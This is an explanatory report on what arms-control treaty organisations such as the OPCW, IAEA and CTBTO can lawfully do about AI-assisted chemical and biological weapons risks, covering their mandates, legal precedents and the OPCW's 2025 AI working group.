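# International institutions and AI governance: what arms-control treaty organisations can do without being AI regulators

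## What arms-control treaty organisations do and how AI reached them

States set up arms-control treaty organisations to carry out treaties in which they have renounced or limited a weapon. The best-known example in chemistry is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which inspects chemical plants and investigates reports of gas attacks. Artificial intelligence has become relevant to these organisations, though none of them regulates it, because it now assists with the kinds of science their treaties cover.

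An AI regulator has legal power to set binding rules for those who build or deploy AI, check whether they comply and impose consequences if they do not. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose models and can fine them. A treaty organisation deals with states, and reaches companies, universities and laboratories only through the law of the country they are in. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 experts accepted that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The group's 16 recommendations concern what the OPCW and its member states can do without that mandate.

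### The five bodies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, created the OPCW. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* counts 193 states bound by the treaty; Israel has signed but not ratified it. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in 2023, so routine inspections now mostly cover the civilian chemical industry. For 2026, member states approved a budget of 82.9 million euros and 210 industry inspections (OPCW, 2025). About 33 million euros of that budget goes to verification, which means checking whether states comply with the treaty. The organisation has about 500 staff. If a state breaks the rules, the other members can suspend some of its rights, as they did with Syria in 2021, or take the case to the United Nations.

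Biological weapons have a treaty but no organisation. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025), in a background paper headed *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological ... Weapons*, put its membership at 189 states. The Unit itself dates from 2006. It sits in the Geneva branch of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, and the states parties pay for it. In 2022 they agreed to enlarge it from three staff to four. The Unit organises meetings, runs a database of offers and requests for assistance, and collects the yearly reports in which states describe their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. The record for those reports stood at 113 states in September 2025, so a good third of the membership sends nothing. The Unit cannot inspect anyone. A state that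 suspects a breach can ask the Security Council to investigate. (For convenience, "treaty organisation" here also covers small secretariat units like this one.)

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna is older and far larger than the OPCW, and arms control is only part of its work. Its statute took effect on 29 July 1957 and gives it two jobs, to promote nuclear energy and to check that states do not divert it to weapons. The checks, called safeguards, are carried out under agreements with individual states, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of these agreements. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 locations. It reports about 2,560 staff from more than 100 countries. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at 442.1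 million euros, including 171.4 million for nuclear verification, roughly five times what the OPCW has for the same purpose. These sums are what members owe, which can differ from what they pay. In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it could cover operations only until mid-August, and the European Union responded in *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) by calling on members to settle their debts.

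The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it has never entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. In the meantime, a preparatory commission (CTBTO) does the work, with about 300 staff in Vienna and a budget of around 130 million US dollars a year. Most of its effort goes into a worldwide network of seismic, underwater, infrasound and radioactivity sensors. The commission passes the data to the states that have signed, and they judge for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test. It may not send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty is in force.

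The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in force since 1983, is a framework for separate protocols on weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has just under 130 parties, a support unit in Geneva with a handful of staff, and no inspectors. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014.

| Body | Start | States | Staff | Yearly budget | Means of checking |
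|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | 1997 | 193 parties | About 500 | €82.9 million (2026) | Declarations, inspections, investigations of alleged use |
| Biological Weapons Convention and its support unit | Treaty 1975, unit 2006 | 189 parties | 4 posts | No organisation to fund; states parties pay for the unit | None of its own; states exchange yearly reports |
| IAEA | 1957 | 180 members (September 2025) | About 2,560 | €442.1 million (2026, regular budget) | Safeguards inspections, cameras, sampling |
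| CTBTO preparatory commission | 1996 | 187 signatories | About 300 | About $130 million | Sensor network; inspections only once the treaty is in force |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1983 | Just under 130 parties | A handful | No organisation to fund; states parties pay for meetings and unit | None |

These organisations differ in size, which affects what work they can take on. A task that the IAEA could give to a department would, under the Biological Weapons Convention, go to one of four people who also have to prepare the next conference.

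### How a treaty organisation works

States parties hold the authority and exercise it through policy-making organs, the meetings at which they decide for the organisation. At the OPCW these are the Conference of the States Parties, which includes every member, and the Executive Council, whose 41 members the Conference elects for two-year terms. The IAEA similarly has a General Conference of all members and a 35-state Board of Governors. Together they determine policy and oversee the agency's work (IAEA, 2025).

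The permanent staff form the secretariat, which a Director-General heads at both the OPCW and the IAEA. Secretariats have expertise and considerable influence over what reaches the agenda, but they can spend only what states have approved. At the OPCW, the Director-General drafts the budget every two years, the Council examines the draft and forwards it, and the Conference adopts it. For 2026 and 2027, the Conference set the number of industry inspections for each year, authorised the staff posts and called on 32 states in arrears to pay. A Director-General who wanted to hire data scientists would have to do so within limits like these.

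Each state party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has a national authority, the office that carries out the convention at home and deals with the OPCW. If a company makes a listed chemical above a certain quantity, national law obliges it to tell the national authority, which includes the plant in the declaration the state submits to the OPCW. The OPCW's secretariat checks the declaration and may select the plant for inspection. If it does, the national authority hosts the inspectors, who report back to The Hague. If the company has lied, its own government prosecutes it, and the OPCW takes up any dispute with the state. The Biological Weapons Convention has a more limited version of this arrangement. Its members agreed in 2006 that each should name a national contact point, whose duties include preparing the yearly report.

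Voting rules also vary. The OPCW seeks consensus, which any one state can block by objecting, but its Conference can fall back on a two-thirds majority. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such fallback in practice. Its members set aside three days in December 2025 for their annual meeting, and 119 delegations came. According to the meeting's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), they could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and they held their final session on the first day. They did set the dates of the 2026 meetings.

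### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what states must declare and what inspectors may routinely visit. The ban itself is wider, covering any toxic chemical, listed or not, that someone makes, holds or uses for a purpose the treaty does not permit. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

Chlorine is the standard example. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with it and factories use it to make plastics, so no treaty could sensibly ban it, and it appears on none of the schedules. But a cylinder of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone drops it on a town to choke people. In January 2023, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had done this at Douma in April 2018. Quantity also matters, since a laboratory may keep a few grams of a highly toxic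 substance to test gas masks but could hardly justify keeping a tonne for that purpose.

The Biological Weapons Convention similarly forbids agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and it does not list specific agents or toxins.

This drafting choice, made decades ago for other reasons, also helps address the risks from AI. If software proposes a poison that no chemist has ever described, the poison is on no schedule, but making it as a weapon is already illegal. It may still go undetected, because declarations and routine inspections depend heavily on the schedules. The OPCW's working group suggested that AI could also help the organisation anticipate threats that its schedules do not capture.

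### Where AI touches their fields

AI became a serious subject for arms-control treaty organisations through drug discovery. In "Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery", Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) reported that software for finding medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules, including known nerve agents. They made none of these substances. The work began with an invitation to a conference that a Swiss government laboratory holds on new science and the weapons treaties, which helps explain why diplomats heard of it so quickly. The result is now old by the standards of the field, and the tools have since advanced.

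Chemists now use AI at several stages of developing a substance. Some models predict a molecule's properties, including how poisonous it is, from data on molecules already measured. Others plan synthesis by working backwards from the desired molecule to simpler ingredients, a procedure known as retrosynthesis. The working group found these planning tools sold as online subscriptions and company software, and also free to download and run on one's own computer. Some vendors make little or no attempt to identify their users. This matters, according to the group's report, because making a chemical warfare agent has always required know-how gained through years of correcting failed reactions in the laboratory, as well as ingredients and equipment that are hard to get. Planning software can supply part of that know-how but not the ingredients.

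General-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots, raise a broader concern because they answer technical questions in plain language and people can use them without training in chemistry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, includes chemical weapons among the risks it studies. According to the working group, the Forum's main worry is that AI could lower the barrier to designing such weapons.

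Automated laboratories could affect the treaties in a different way, by making inspections harder. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The working group cites the research organisation RAND, which counted 15 organisations that run such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result, with little human involvement. Both are useful in legitimate research, especially to scientists without a well-equipped laboratory of their own. Inspectors have traditionally looked for a site, its equipment and people with the right skills, all in one place. If the person designing an experiment is in one country and the robot is in another, the state that should declare the activity may not know about it. This is still more a future problem than a present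 one, because most highly automated laboratories belong to advanced research institutions. The working group notes that cost, intellectual property and security concerns make their spread hard to predict.

AI-aided design also came up at the August 2026 talks on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, records that the Brazilian chair opened the talks by pointing to recent reports of AI-designed viruses unknown in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and the collective ability to govern them, and also spoke of the opportunities for medicine. The delegates then spent much of the day discussing whether they could formally accept wording they had already agreed to informally.

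The nuclear bodies have dealt with AI mainly as a tool for sorting images and signals from their cameras and sensors. Those working on the chemical and biological weapons treaties face the harder question of whether AI makes the banned weapons easier to obtain.

### How large is the risk?

In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns weapons of kinds that already exist. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A developer has commercial reasons not to describe its product as dangerous, which gives the classification some weight. But it is a judgement about what a model might enable, and it does not show that anyone has come closer to a weapon by using one.

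"Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a written examination of a model because it measures what people can do in practice. It suggests that practical skill is a real obstacle and that good answers from a model do not remove it.

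The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The trial used models from the middle of 2025, more than a year older than Claude Opus 5.5, and AI has advanced quickly since. Its participants were beginners, so it does not show how much a trained chemist or biologist would gain. It tested biology, and chemistry has its own difficulties. Its result was not statistically significant, but that does not rule out a modest benefit. On present evidence, it would be wrong to say that a chatbot turns a layman into a weapon-maker, but it would also be rash to assume that the newest models give no help to someone with training and equipment. Automated laboratories add to the uncertainty, because the trial studied novices doing the bench work themselves and did not test what happens when a robot does it.

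## Deciding whether an AI task falls within the mandate

Before a treaty organisation takes on AI-related work, its lawyers and member states need to find a legal basis for it. The treaties do not mention AI. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and the Biological Weapons Convention about two decades earlier. The work therefore has to fit the organisation's mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that a treaty, or a later decision of its states parties, gives it. International law has two rules for judging the fit, and they are in tension.

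### Implied powers and the principle of speciality

The International Court of Justice gave the classic statement of the more generous rule, implied powers, in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). Gunmen in Jerusalem had killed the United Nations mediator, Count Folke Bernadotte, in September 1948, and the General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such an injury. The UN Charter gives no express power to claim on a victim's behalf, so the Court considered what the UN's work requires. The UN sends people on dangerous missions, and their own governments may be unable or unwilling to bring a claim for them. An agent who relied on his home state for protection would also be less independent of that state. The Court concluded that the UN must have the power, because an organisation holds those powers that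 its founding text confers "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". A power that would merely be useful does not meet this standard.

The stricter rule is the principle of speciality. States have general competence, but an international organisation has only the powers its founders gave it for particular common purposes. The International Court of Justice (1996) applied this principle when it declined, by eleven votes to three, to answer a question from the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO). The assembly had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given their effects on health and the environment.

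The WHO had a serious case, since its experts had concluded that preventing nuclear war was the only way to deal with the health effects, and its constitution allows it to take all necessary action to reach its objective. The Court accepted that the WHO could study those effects and prepare for them, but found that none of the 22 functions in the WHO's constitution depended on whether a weapon was legal, because the health effects would be the same either way. It also held that questions of armaments belong to the United Nations itself. In the Court's view, an agency's special purpose would mean very little if the agency could take up the legality of a weapon just by showing that the weapon affected its objectives. On the same day, the Court did answer a similar question from the General Assembly, whose competence is much wider.

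The same reasoning applies to a body considering work on AI in general. AI might help someone design a nerve agent, and the OPCW may study that effect, warn its members and prepare for it. It does not follow that the OPCW may judge whether a general-purpose model is safe or lawful. The parallel is imperfect, because the OPCW is not a UN specialised agency and the Court's remarks on the division of work within the UN system apply to it less directly. The principle of speciality, however, covers every international organisation. It also allows a body to exercise its functions to their full extent unless its statute restricts them. The Court quoted its predecessor's ruling on the European Commission of the Danube to this effect.

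According to the 1996 opinion, a resolution can follow all the voting rules and still exceed the organisation's powers. The opinion also treats members' long acceptance of a kind of work as evidence of what their treaty allows. The WHO's earlier resolutions, however, had dealt only with health effects, and a single contested resolution did not amount to a practice. The OPCW has a better record of practice on AI. Its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, included a section on big data, informatics and AI in its report to the 2018 review conference, well before the OPCW set up its working group on the subject.

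### What the treaties offer

Most AI work at the OPCW can rest on the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, which creates the organisation. The article contains several separate grounds:

- In its verification activities, the organisation must consider measures to make use of advances in science and technology. This supports AI tools for checking declarations or analysing samples.
- The Conference of the States Parties must review scientific and technological developments that could affect the convention, with the Scientific Advisory Board to provide specialised advice.
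- The secretariat must give states technical assistance and technical evaluation in carrying out the convention, including the evaluation of "scheduled and unscheduled chemicals". A state that came across an unfamiliar molecule proposed by software could ask for help under this heading.

Article VIII also requires the OPCW to verify compliance in the least intrusive way that is effective, request only the information it needs, and protect what it learns about civil and military sites. The OPCW could not justify requesting more company data solely because the data would improve an AI system.

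Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers means of protection against chemical weapons, including detectors, alarms, protective clothing, antidotes and advice on using them. It obliges the secretariat to keep a data bank on these means and, when a state asks and resources allow, to advise on that state's protective programme. AI that helps a detector recognise a gas, or that simulates an attack to train rescue crews, clearly falls within the article, but tools with no protective purpose do not.

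Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, on peaceful chemistry, can be used to support or oppose AI proposals. States agree to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and scientific information for permitted purposes, which is a good basis for sharing AI skills between richer and poorer members. But they also agree not to maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede peaceful chemistry and are incompatible with their obligations, and not to use the convention to justify measures it does not provide for. A government that opposed controls on synthesis-planning software could cite these commitments against them.

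The Biological Weapons Convention offers much less. It obliges states to consult one another, provides for assistance to a state that the Security Council finds in danger, and promotes peaceful exchange in biology. Review conferences must take new scientific and technological developments into account. But the text creates no secretariat, scientific board or inspectorate, so it gives no institution duties that could imply further powers. The 2006 review conference created the Implementation Support Unit, and later review conferences have had to renew it. The Unit's staff must therefore look for their authority in those conferences' decisions rather than in the treaty.

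### Four routes to a new task

Even where the treaty supports a task, someone has to authorise it. The OPCW has four ways to do this, and they get much harder from the first to the last.

| Route | Who decides | Votes needed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-General's initiative | The Director-General, after consulting the scientific board where a working group is involved | None | Months |
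| Decision of the policy-making organs | Executive Council or Conference | Council: 28 of 41 members. Conference: consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those present and voting | About a month for a special session, otherwise up to a year |
| Review conference | All states parties | The Conference's rule on paper, consensus by custom | Once every five years |
| Amendment | An amendment conference, then national ratification | A majority of all states parties, with none against | Probably years |

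The AI working group was set up by the simplest procedure. Article VIII allows the Director-General to create temporary groups of scientific experts, in consultation with members of the Scientific Advisory Board. He announced the AI group to the Executive Council in July 2024, and it worked throughout 2025. The European Union and the United States paid for its activities, and China hosted one of its meetings, so governments that agree on little else in The Hague all contributed. But the group could only make recommendations, and acting on them takes money that states have approved or donated.

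The Council or the Conference decides anything larger. Council decisions need the votes of two-thirds of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In the Conference, the chair must defer a contested vote for 24 hours to seek consensus before the two-thirds rule applies. The Conference meets every year, but one third of the members can call a special session, which must normally open within 30 days of the request.

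A review conference can set priorities for the following five years, and it has an explicit duty to consider new science. Legally it is a special session of the Conference and could vote, but review conferences under any treaty seldom adopt anything by vote, as CBW Events observed before the 2018 meeting. This gives each government more power to block decisions than the treaty text does. The fifth review conference took place in 2023, so the next is due in 2028, which is a long wait given how fast AI is changing.

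Amending a treaty to cover a contested subject is close to impossible. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, one third of the states parties must first support considering the proposal. At an amendment conference, a majority of all members (97 of 193) must then vote for it, with none against. Every state that voted in favour must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect for anyone.

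Article XV has a lighter procedure for administrative and technical changes to the annexes, which covers all changes to the lists of chemicals. The Director-General has up to 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the Council has up to 90 days from receipt to make its recommendation. If no state objects in the following 90 days, the change is approved and normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the members. If a state objects to a recommended change, the Conference decides under its usual rule for matters of substance. States used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the lists. They could do the same for a dangerous family of molecules found using AI, although the process takes about a year. The procedure would not work for listing software, because the annex covers chemicals.

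States under the Biological Weapons Convention have fewer options. The convention has no Director-General who can start a study on his own authority, and the four people in the Unit need a mandate agreed by consensus among the members. The members' failure in December 2025 to adopt even a programme of work shows how hard consensus can be to reach. The convention is formally easier to amend than the OPCW's treaty, since an amendment takes effect once a majority has accepted it, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it.

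### Tsunami warnings after 2004

The CTBTO preparatory commission uses its sensors to detect nuclear explosions. On 26 December 2004, 78 of its stations picked up the earthquake off Sumatra within seconds to minutes, according to the CTBTO's *Northern Sumatra Earthquake and the Subsequent Tsunami on 26 December 2004* (2005). Its data centre sent out its first automatic list of events about two hours later, after the waves had reached the coast of Sumatra. The commission had neither equipment to detect a tsunami nor a mandate to warn of one. Its task before the treaty's entry into force was to build and test a verification system. Its data were confidential and belonged to the signatory states.

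Less than ten weeks after the disaster, the commission met in special session and agreed to explore contributing to a warning system. In a cautious decision (CTBTO, 2005), it authorised technical tests with national authorities and UNESCO-recognised warning organisations, and asked the secretariat to examine the legal framework and the cost. Any contribution had to comply with the treaty and could not divert the commission from its main task. In November 2006, after the trial, the commission approved a permanent arrangement.

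Under the CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007), a warning centre needs UNESCO's approval, may use the data only for tsunami warnings and may not pass them on. Neither side pays the other, and verification always has priority. The commission supplies the data, and the centres issue the warnings. According to the CTBTO's *Tsunami early warning*, the commission's data can arrive up to three minutes earlier than data from some other sources. Agreement probably came so quickly because the new task used equipment that was already running and placed no new duty on any state.

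### Nuclear security after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 raised fears that terrorists might steal nuclear material or sabotage a reactor. The IAEA already had some programmes in this area and had to decide whether to expand them. Its Board of Governors received a first report in late November 2001 and approved an action plan in principle the following March. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Board that the new work would supplement national efforts and not reduce each state's primary responsibility for security, as the IAEA reported at the time. This reassurance mattered because guarding a reactor is a sensitive national function, which the plan gave the agency no power to take over.

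Funding for the programme was harder to settle than authority. The IAEA (2002) estimated the programme's cost at $12 million a year and proposed a further $20 million a year for urgent security equipment. Member states disagreed over how to finance the programme, so the Board agreed to pay for new and expanded activities from voluntary contributions, and the Director General created a Nuclear Security Fund to receive them. By September 2002, contributions and pledges totalled about $8 million, according to the IAEA, or roughly a third of the two-year plan's cost.

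Voluntary funding let the IAEA's nuclear security work start without a dispute over member states' dues, but it also made the work depend on donors. The work began as a response to an emergency, and that dependence has continued. The IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund* still describes voluntary contributions as vital to the programme. An AI programme that started on the same terms could easily remain dependent on donors too.

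### Naming the users of chemical weapons in 2018

The OPCW's fact-finding mission in Syria established whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. A joint OPCW-UN body had identified perpetrators until its mandate lapsed in 2017, when the Security Council could not agree to renew it. In May 2018, eleven states, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, asked for a special session of the Conference. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that more than 64 countries approved the request, which met the one-third requirement.

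The OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records that Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft decision during the two-day session, and that no amendment won more than 23 votes. The draft then passed by 82 votes to 24, with well under half of the OPCW's members in favour. The research institute SIPRI counted a further 26 abstentions. Had those counted as votes, the draft would have needed 88 in favour and failed.

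The OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) cites as its legal basis the Conference's power under Article VIII to decide on any matter within the scope of the convention, the Conference's duty to review compliance, and the secretariat's duty to report doubts about compliance that it cannot resolve. The Conference therefore instructed the secretariat to identify those who had used chemical weapons in Syria. It also allowed the Director-General to provide expertise to any other state that was investigating a chemical attack on its territory and asked for help identifying the perpetrators. The investigators who reported on the Douma attack in 2023 worked under this decision.

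Russia rejected the OPCW's attribution work outright. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of the Russian delegation argued that no OPCW organ had a mandate to assign blame, that only an amendment under Article XV could create one, and that attribution belonged to the Security Council. China has also held that the work oversteps the convention, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria’s Chemical Weapons Program*. India, South Africa and the Philippines also voted against it, so opposition was not limited to Syria's allies.

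The argument that the Conference had the power is stronger than the objection. The convention bans the use of chemical weapons and makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance, which is hard to do without asking who broke the ban. The link between duty and power is much closer than it was for the WHO. The objection still has some legal force, because the Court's 1996 opinion means that winning the vote did not prove the Conference had the power. No court has ruled on the question.

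The political consequences are clearer. In November 2018 the members defeated a Russian-backed draft decision by 82 votes to 30 and, as The Moscow Times (2018) reported, prepared to vote on the OPCW's budget for the first time because Russia and its allies had challenged it. That month's review conference ended without an agreed final document, which Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, put down to disputes over Syria and attribution. Winning a vote on a new task can therefore make later negotiations on other subjects harder for its supporters.

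### A test for AI tasks

The Court's opinions and these precedents suggest four questions to ask about any proposed task:

1. Which provision of the treaty, or which earlier decision of its members, would the task carry out?
2. Does the task stay with the weapons the treaty covers, or does it extend to AI in general?
3. Would it impose a duty on anyone, or pass judgement on a state or company?
4. Can the organisation do the work and pay for it without weakening its main task?

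If nobody can name a treaty provision that covers the task, or if the task extends to AI in general, the organisation lacks the power to do it, and a vote will not grant that power. New duties and judgements require at least a formal decision by the members, and a duty with no basis in the treaty requires an amendment. Resources mostly affect how long the work will last.

A course on AI for the national authorities of the Chemical Weapons Convention falls easily within the mandate. The working group recommended such a programme, covering current AI capabilities, signs of misuse and data handling. Article VIII supports it as technical assistance, Article XI supports it as an exchange of scientific information, and Article X supports any part that deals with emergency response. Attendance would be voluntary, and no one would be assessed. The Director-General could begin with a pilot funded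 from the existing training budget or donations, and the Conference would need to act only if the programme required regular funding. The content has to stay close to the convention. Lessons on recognising suspicious requests to synthesis software belong in the course, but a general introduction to AI for civil servants would be hard to justify.

Safety testing of general-purpose models is much harder to fit within the mandate. Developers and government institutes test these models for many dangers, including cyberattacks and deception, most of which have nothing to do with chemistry. No article of the convention covers that work. The OPCW could argue that an unsafe model might one day help someone make a chemical weapon, but the Court rejected that form of argument when the WHO relied on the effects of nuclear war.

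A narrower request could fall within the mandate. For example, a member state's testing institute might want to know whether a model gives real help with making nerve agents, and ask the OPCW for chemists to review the test questions and assess the answers. The secretariat could treat this as technical assistance to help the state carry out the convention, since states must prevent people under their jurisdiction from making such weapons. The arrangement would resemble the one for tsunami warnings, with the OPCW supplying expertise and the national institute running the tests and deciding how to act on the results. Because the work would involve sensitive chemical knowledge and could set a precedent, a prudent Director-General would ask the Executive Council first, even if the treaty did not require it.

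The convention gives the OPCW no right to demand access to a company's AI model for testing and no power to delay the model's release. Creating such powers would take an amendment, which any one of the 193 members could defeat by voting against it.

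## Keeping watch on AI through scientific advice

The OPCW cannot demand access to AI models, so it depends on people willing to explain what the models can do. Most of this advice comes through its Scientific Advisory Board. The board's 25 members serve limited terms as individuals, not government representatives, according to the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026). Temporary working groups, like the one on AI, bring in outsiders when a subject needs more specialised knowledge. The members of the Biological Weapons Convention are still negotiating over their own advisory body.

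### How the OPCW came to study AI

The board began following developments related to AI more than a decade before the OPCW set up a group to study them. It covered them mostly in its reports for the five-yearly review conferences. In 2012 it noted that scientists were sharing more data and that databases of chemicals, particularly biologically active chemicals, were growing. Developers now train chemistry models on this kind of data. Participants at a 2017 workshop in Brazil discussed uses of AI, and in 2018 the board recommended that it and the secretariat keep assessing computational chemistry, big data and AI.

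The follow-up was slow. The board held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, four years after that recommendation and three months after Urbina and colleagues published their study of toxic molecules. In its 2023 report, the board advised the OPCW to monitor AI-assisted chemistry closely for both opportunities and risks. The Director-General replied that the spread of AI had been particularly striking.

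After that the OPCW moved faster. In April 2024 the Director-General invited ten experts, two of them board members, to a two-day meeting on AI. He announced the working group in July, and in October the OPCW and Morocco held a conference on AI in Rabat, with 190 participants from 46 member states, about a quarter of the membership. More than six and a half years passed between the board's 2018 report and the working group's first day, although the OPCW's account of these steps describes more than a decade of monitoring.

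### How the working group operated

The group had a one-year mandate for 2025 and members from 14 member states. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, by the board's secretary, Hotchkiss, and the group's vice-chair, Mousannif, lists 12 outside experts and three board members, drawn from universities, industry and the armed forces. The Director-General appointed the chair, Catharina Müller-Buschbaum, a board member who works for the consultancy Accenture.

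He also set the terms of reference, which asked for the state of the art and likely near-term progress in six technical areas:

- predicting how to synthesise a chemical, including by retrosynthesis;
- automated and remote production of chemicals;
- the curation, protection and reliability of data;
- predicting the properties of chemicals and the spectra that identify them;
- combining data from several sensors to detect chemicals;
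- simulation and training.

For each area, the group had to describe what had recently become possible, what limits remained and which non-technical factors might speed or slow progress. Six further questions were about the convention itself, including how to recognise misuse and which AI tools were mature enough for the OPCW to use.

The group divided its work among four subgroups. The full group met in The Hague in April and September and in Shanghai in June, and held online meetings every two weeks for most of the year. It heard 26 presentations, including 13 from invited experts, ten from its own members and three from OPCW staff, who explained what inspectors and verification officers need. Members used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to combine their contributions into draft text, which they then reviewed. A smaller team met in December to prepare the final report,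 and the OPCW published it in March 2026.

### What the group found about misuse

The group concluded that AI can reduce the time and expertise needed to plan the synthesis of a toxic chemical. How much it helps depends on the molecule. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025), the subgroup on synthesis agreed in April that working out how to make a compound was "largely a solved problem". By June its members had reviewed several publicly available tools, and the OPCW's *Summary of the Second Meeting* (2025) records a more cautious view. The tools mostly led users to routes that chemists had already published. Finding a new route to a complex molecule required more advanced software, and judging whether it would work still required deep expertise. Both views can be true if the first applies to familiar molecules and the second to unfamiliar ones, but someone who read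 only the April summary would be more alarmed.

The subgroup also said that retrosynthesis software is useful only to someone who already knows which molecule to start from. Other programs can propose variants of known agents, but so many that defending authorities with limited resources would struggle to decide which ones matter. Only laboratory tests can confirm what a new molecule does, so the subgroup saw testing as a bottleneck and a possible point at which to watch for misuse.

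Some of the most direct evidence comes from a master's thesis at the Vienna University of Technology, for which Mariella Steinöcker compared six planning tools on two precursors, the starting materials for other chemicals. The tools proposed 34 routes, and she tried four in the laboratory. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) reports that some reactions gave the intended product, while others failed because the AI's suggestion was wrong, the reaction did not repeat reliably or the technical standard of the work was too low. Four routes to two small molecules are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the experiment shows why a list of proposed routes overstates what a user could make.

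The evidence on automated laboratories was mixed. Stanisław Jastrzębski of the software company molecule.one estimated that 30% to 50% of chemical reactions fail, and cited a failure rate of 35% for one type of reaction. If each step failed 35% of the time, a five-step synthesis would work at the first attempt only about 12% of the time, which makes it hard to leave a long synthesis to a machine. Jason Hein, a member of the group who builds self-driving laboratories, described an automated reactor that made up for some of a first-year student's lack of skill by giving feedback during the work, enabling the student to carry out a complex synthesis.

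By September the subgroup judged that automated laboratories posed limited immediate risk, partly because making and handling toxic chemicals still required considerable human skill.

The group looked further ahead in its final report. AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, can already coordinate several stages of designing and improving a molecule. If a remote laboratory then made the molecule, authorities that look for suspicious purchases would see only part of the activity. Checks within the digital services, such as verifying users' identities and logging the jobs they submit, may therefore become more important.

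### The two recommendations on monitoring

The group made two recommendations about keeping watch on AI, in addition to its proposals on warning signs, vendors and verification. In Recommendation 1, it advised the OPCW to continue monitoring AI, including general advances and industry trends, now that the group's mandate has ended. The OPCW could do this through periodic staff assessments, expert meetings, focus groups under the board or a mixture of these.

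In Recommendation 2, the group asks the OPCW to monitor automated laboratories formally and to develop enough expertise of its own to assess them. This would involve regular contact with leading developers, technical assessments and exercises based on real uses. The group asks for particular attention to remote operation and to the declining need for human expertise.

Recommendation 2 is more useful than Recommendation 1 because exercises would give the OPCW its own evidence. Recommendation 1 doesn't specify how often assessments should happen or who is responsible for them, so the OPCW could comply by holding an occasional meeting. At both the April and June meetings, one subgroup discussed a firmer arrangement, a permanent AI unit under the board. The 16 recommendations don't include this unit, and the OPCW's meeting summaries don't explain why.

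### What expert review can and cannot show

A panel like this can combine knowledge that no single member has. A software engineer may know how well a model plans a synthesis without knowing how hard the product is to purify, and few chemists follow every new model. The panel also gave governments a shared account of the subject, which has some value in the OPCW because its member states disagree so much.

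The group could not measure how much AI helps, because it relied on presentations, published research and discussion and did not run controlled tests of AI models. At the first meeting, Joana Iljazi of Google DeepMind explained how developers carry out such tests. They work out how someone might misuse a model, test it against set danger thresholds and then add safeguards. The group had no results of its own to compare with a company's. It therefore found that AI lowers technical barriers but did not estimate by how much, whereas the trial by Hong and colleagues, despite its limits, measured how much AI helped novices in biology.

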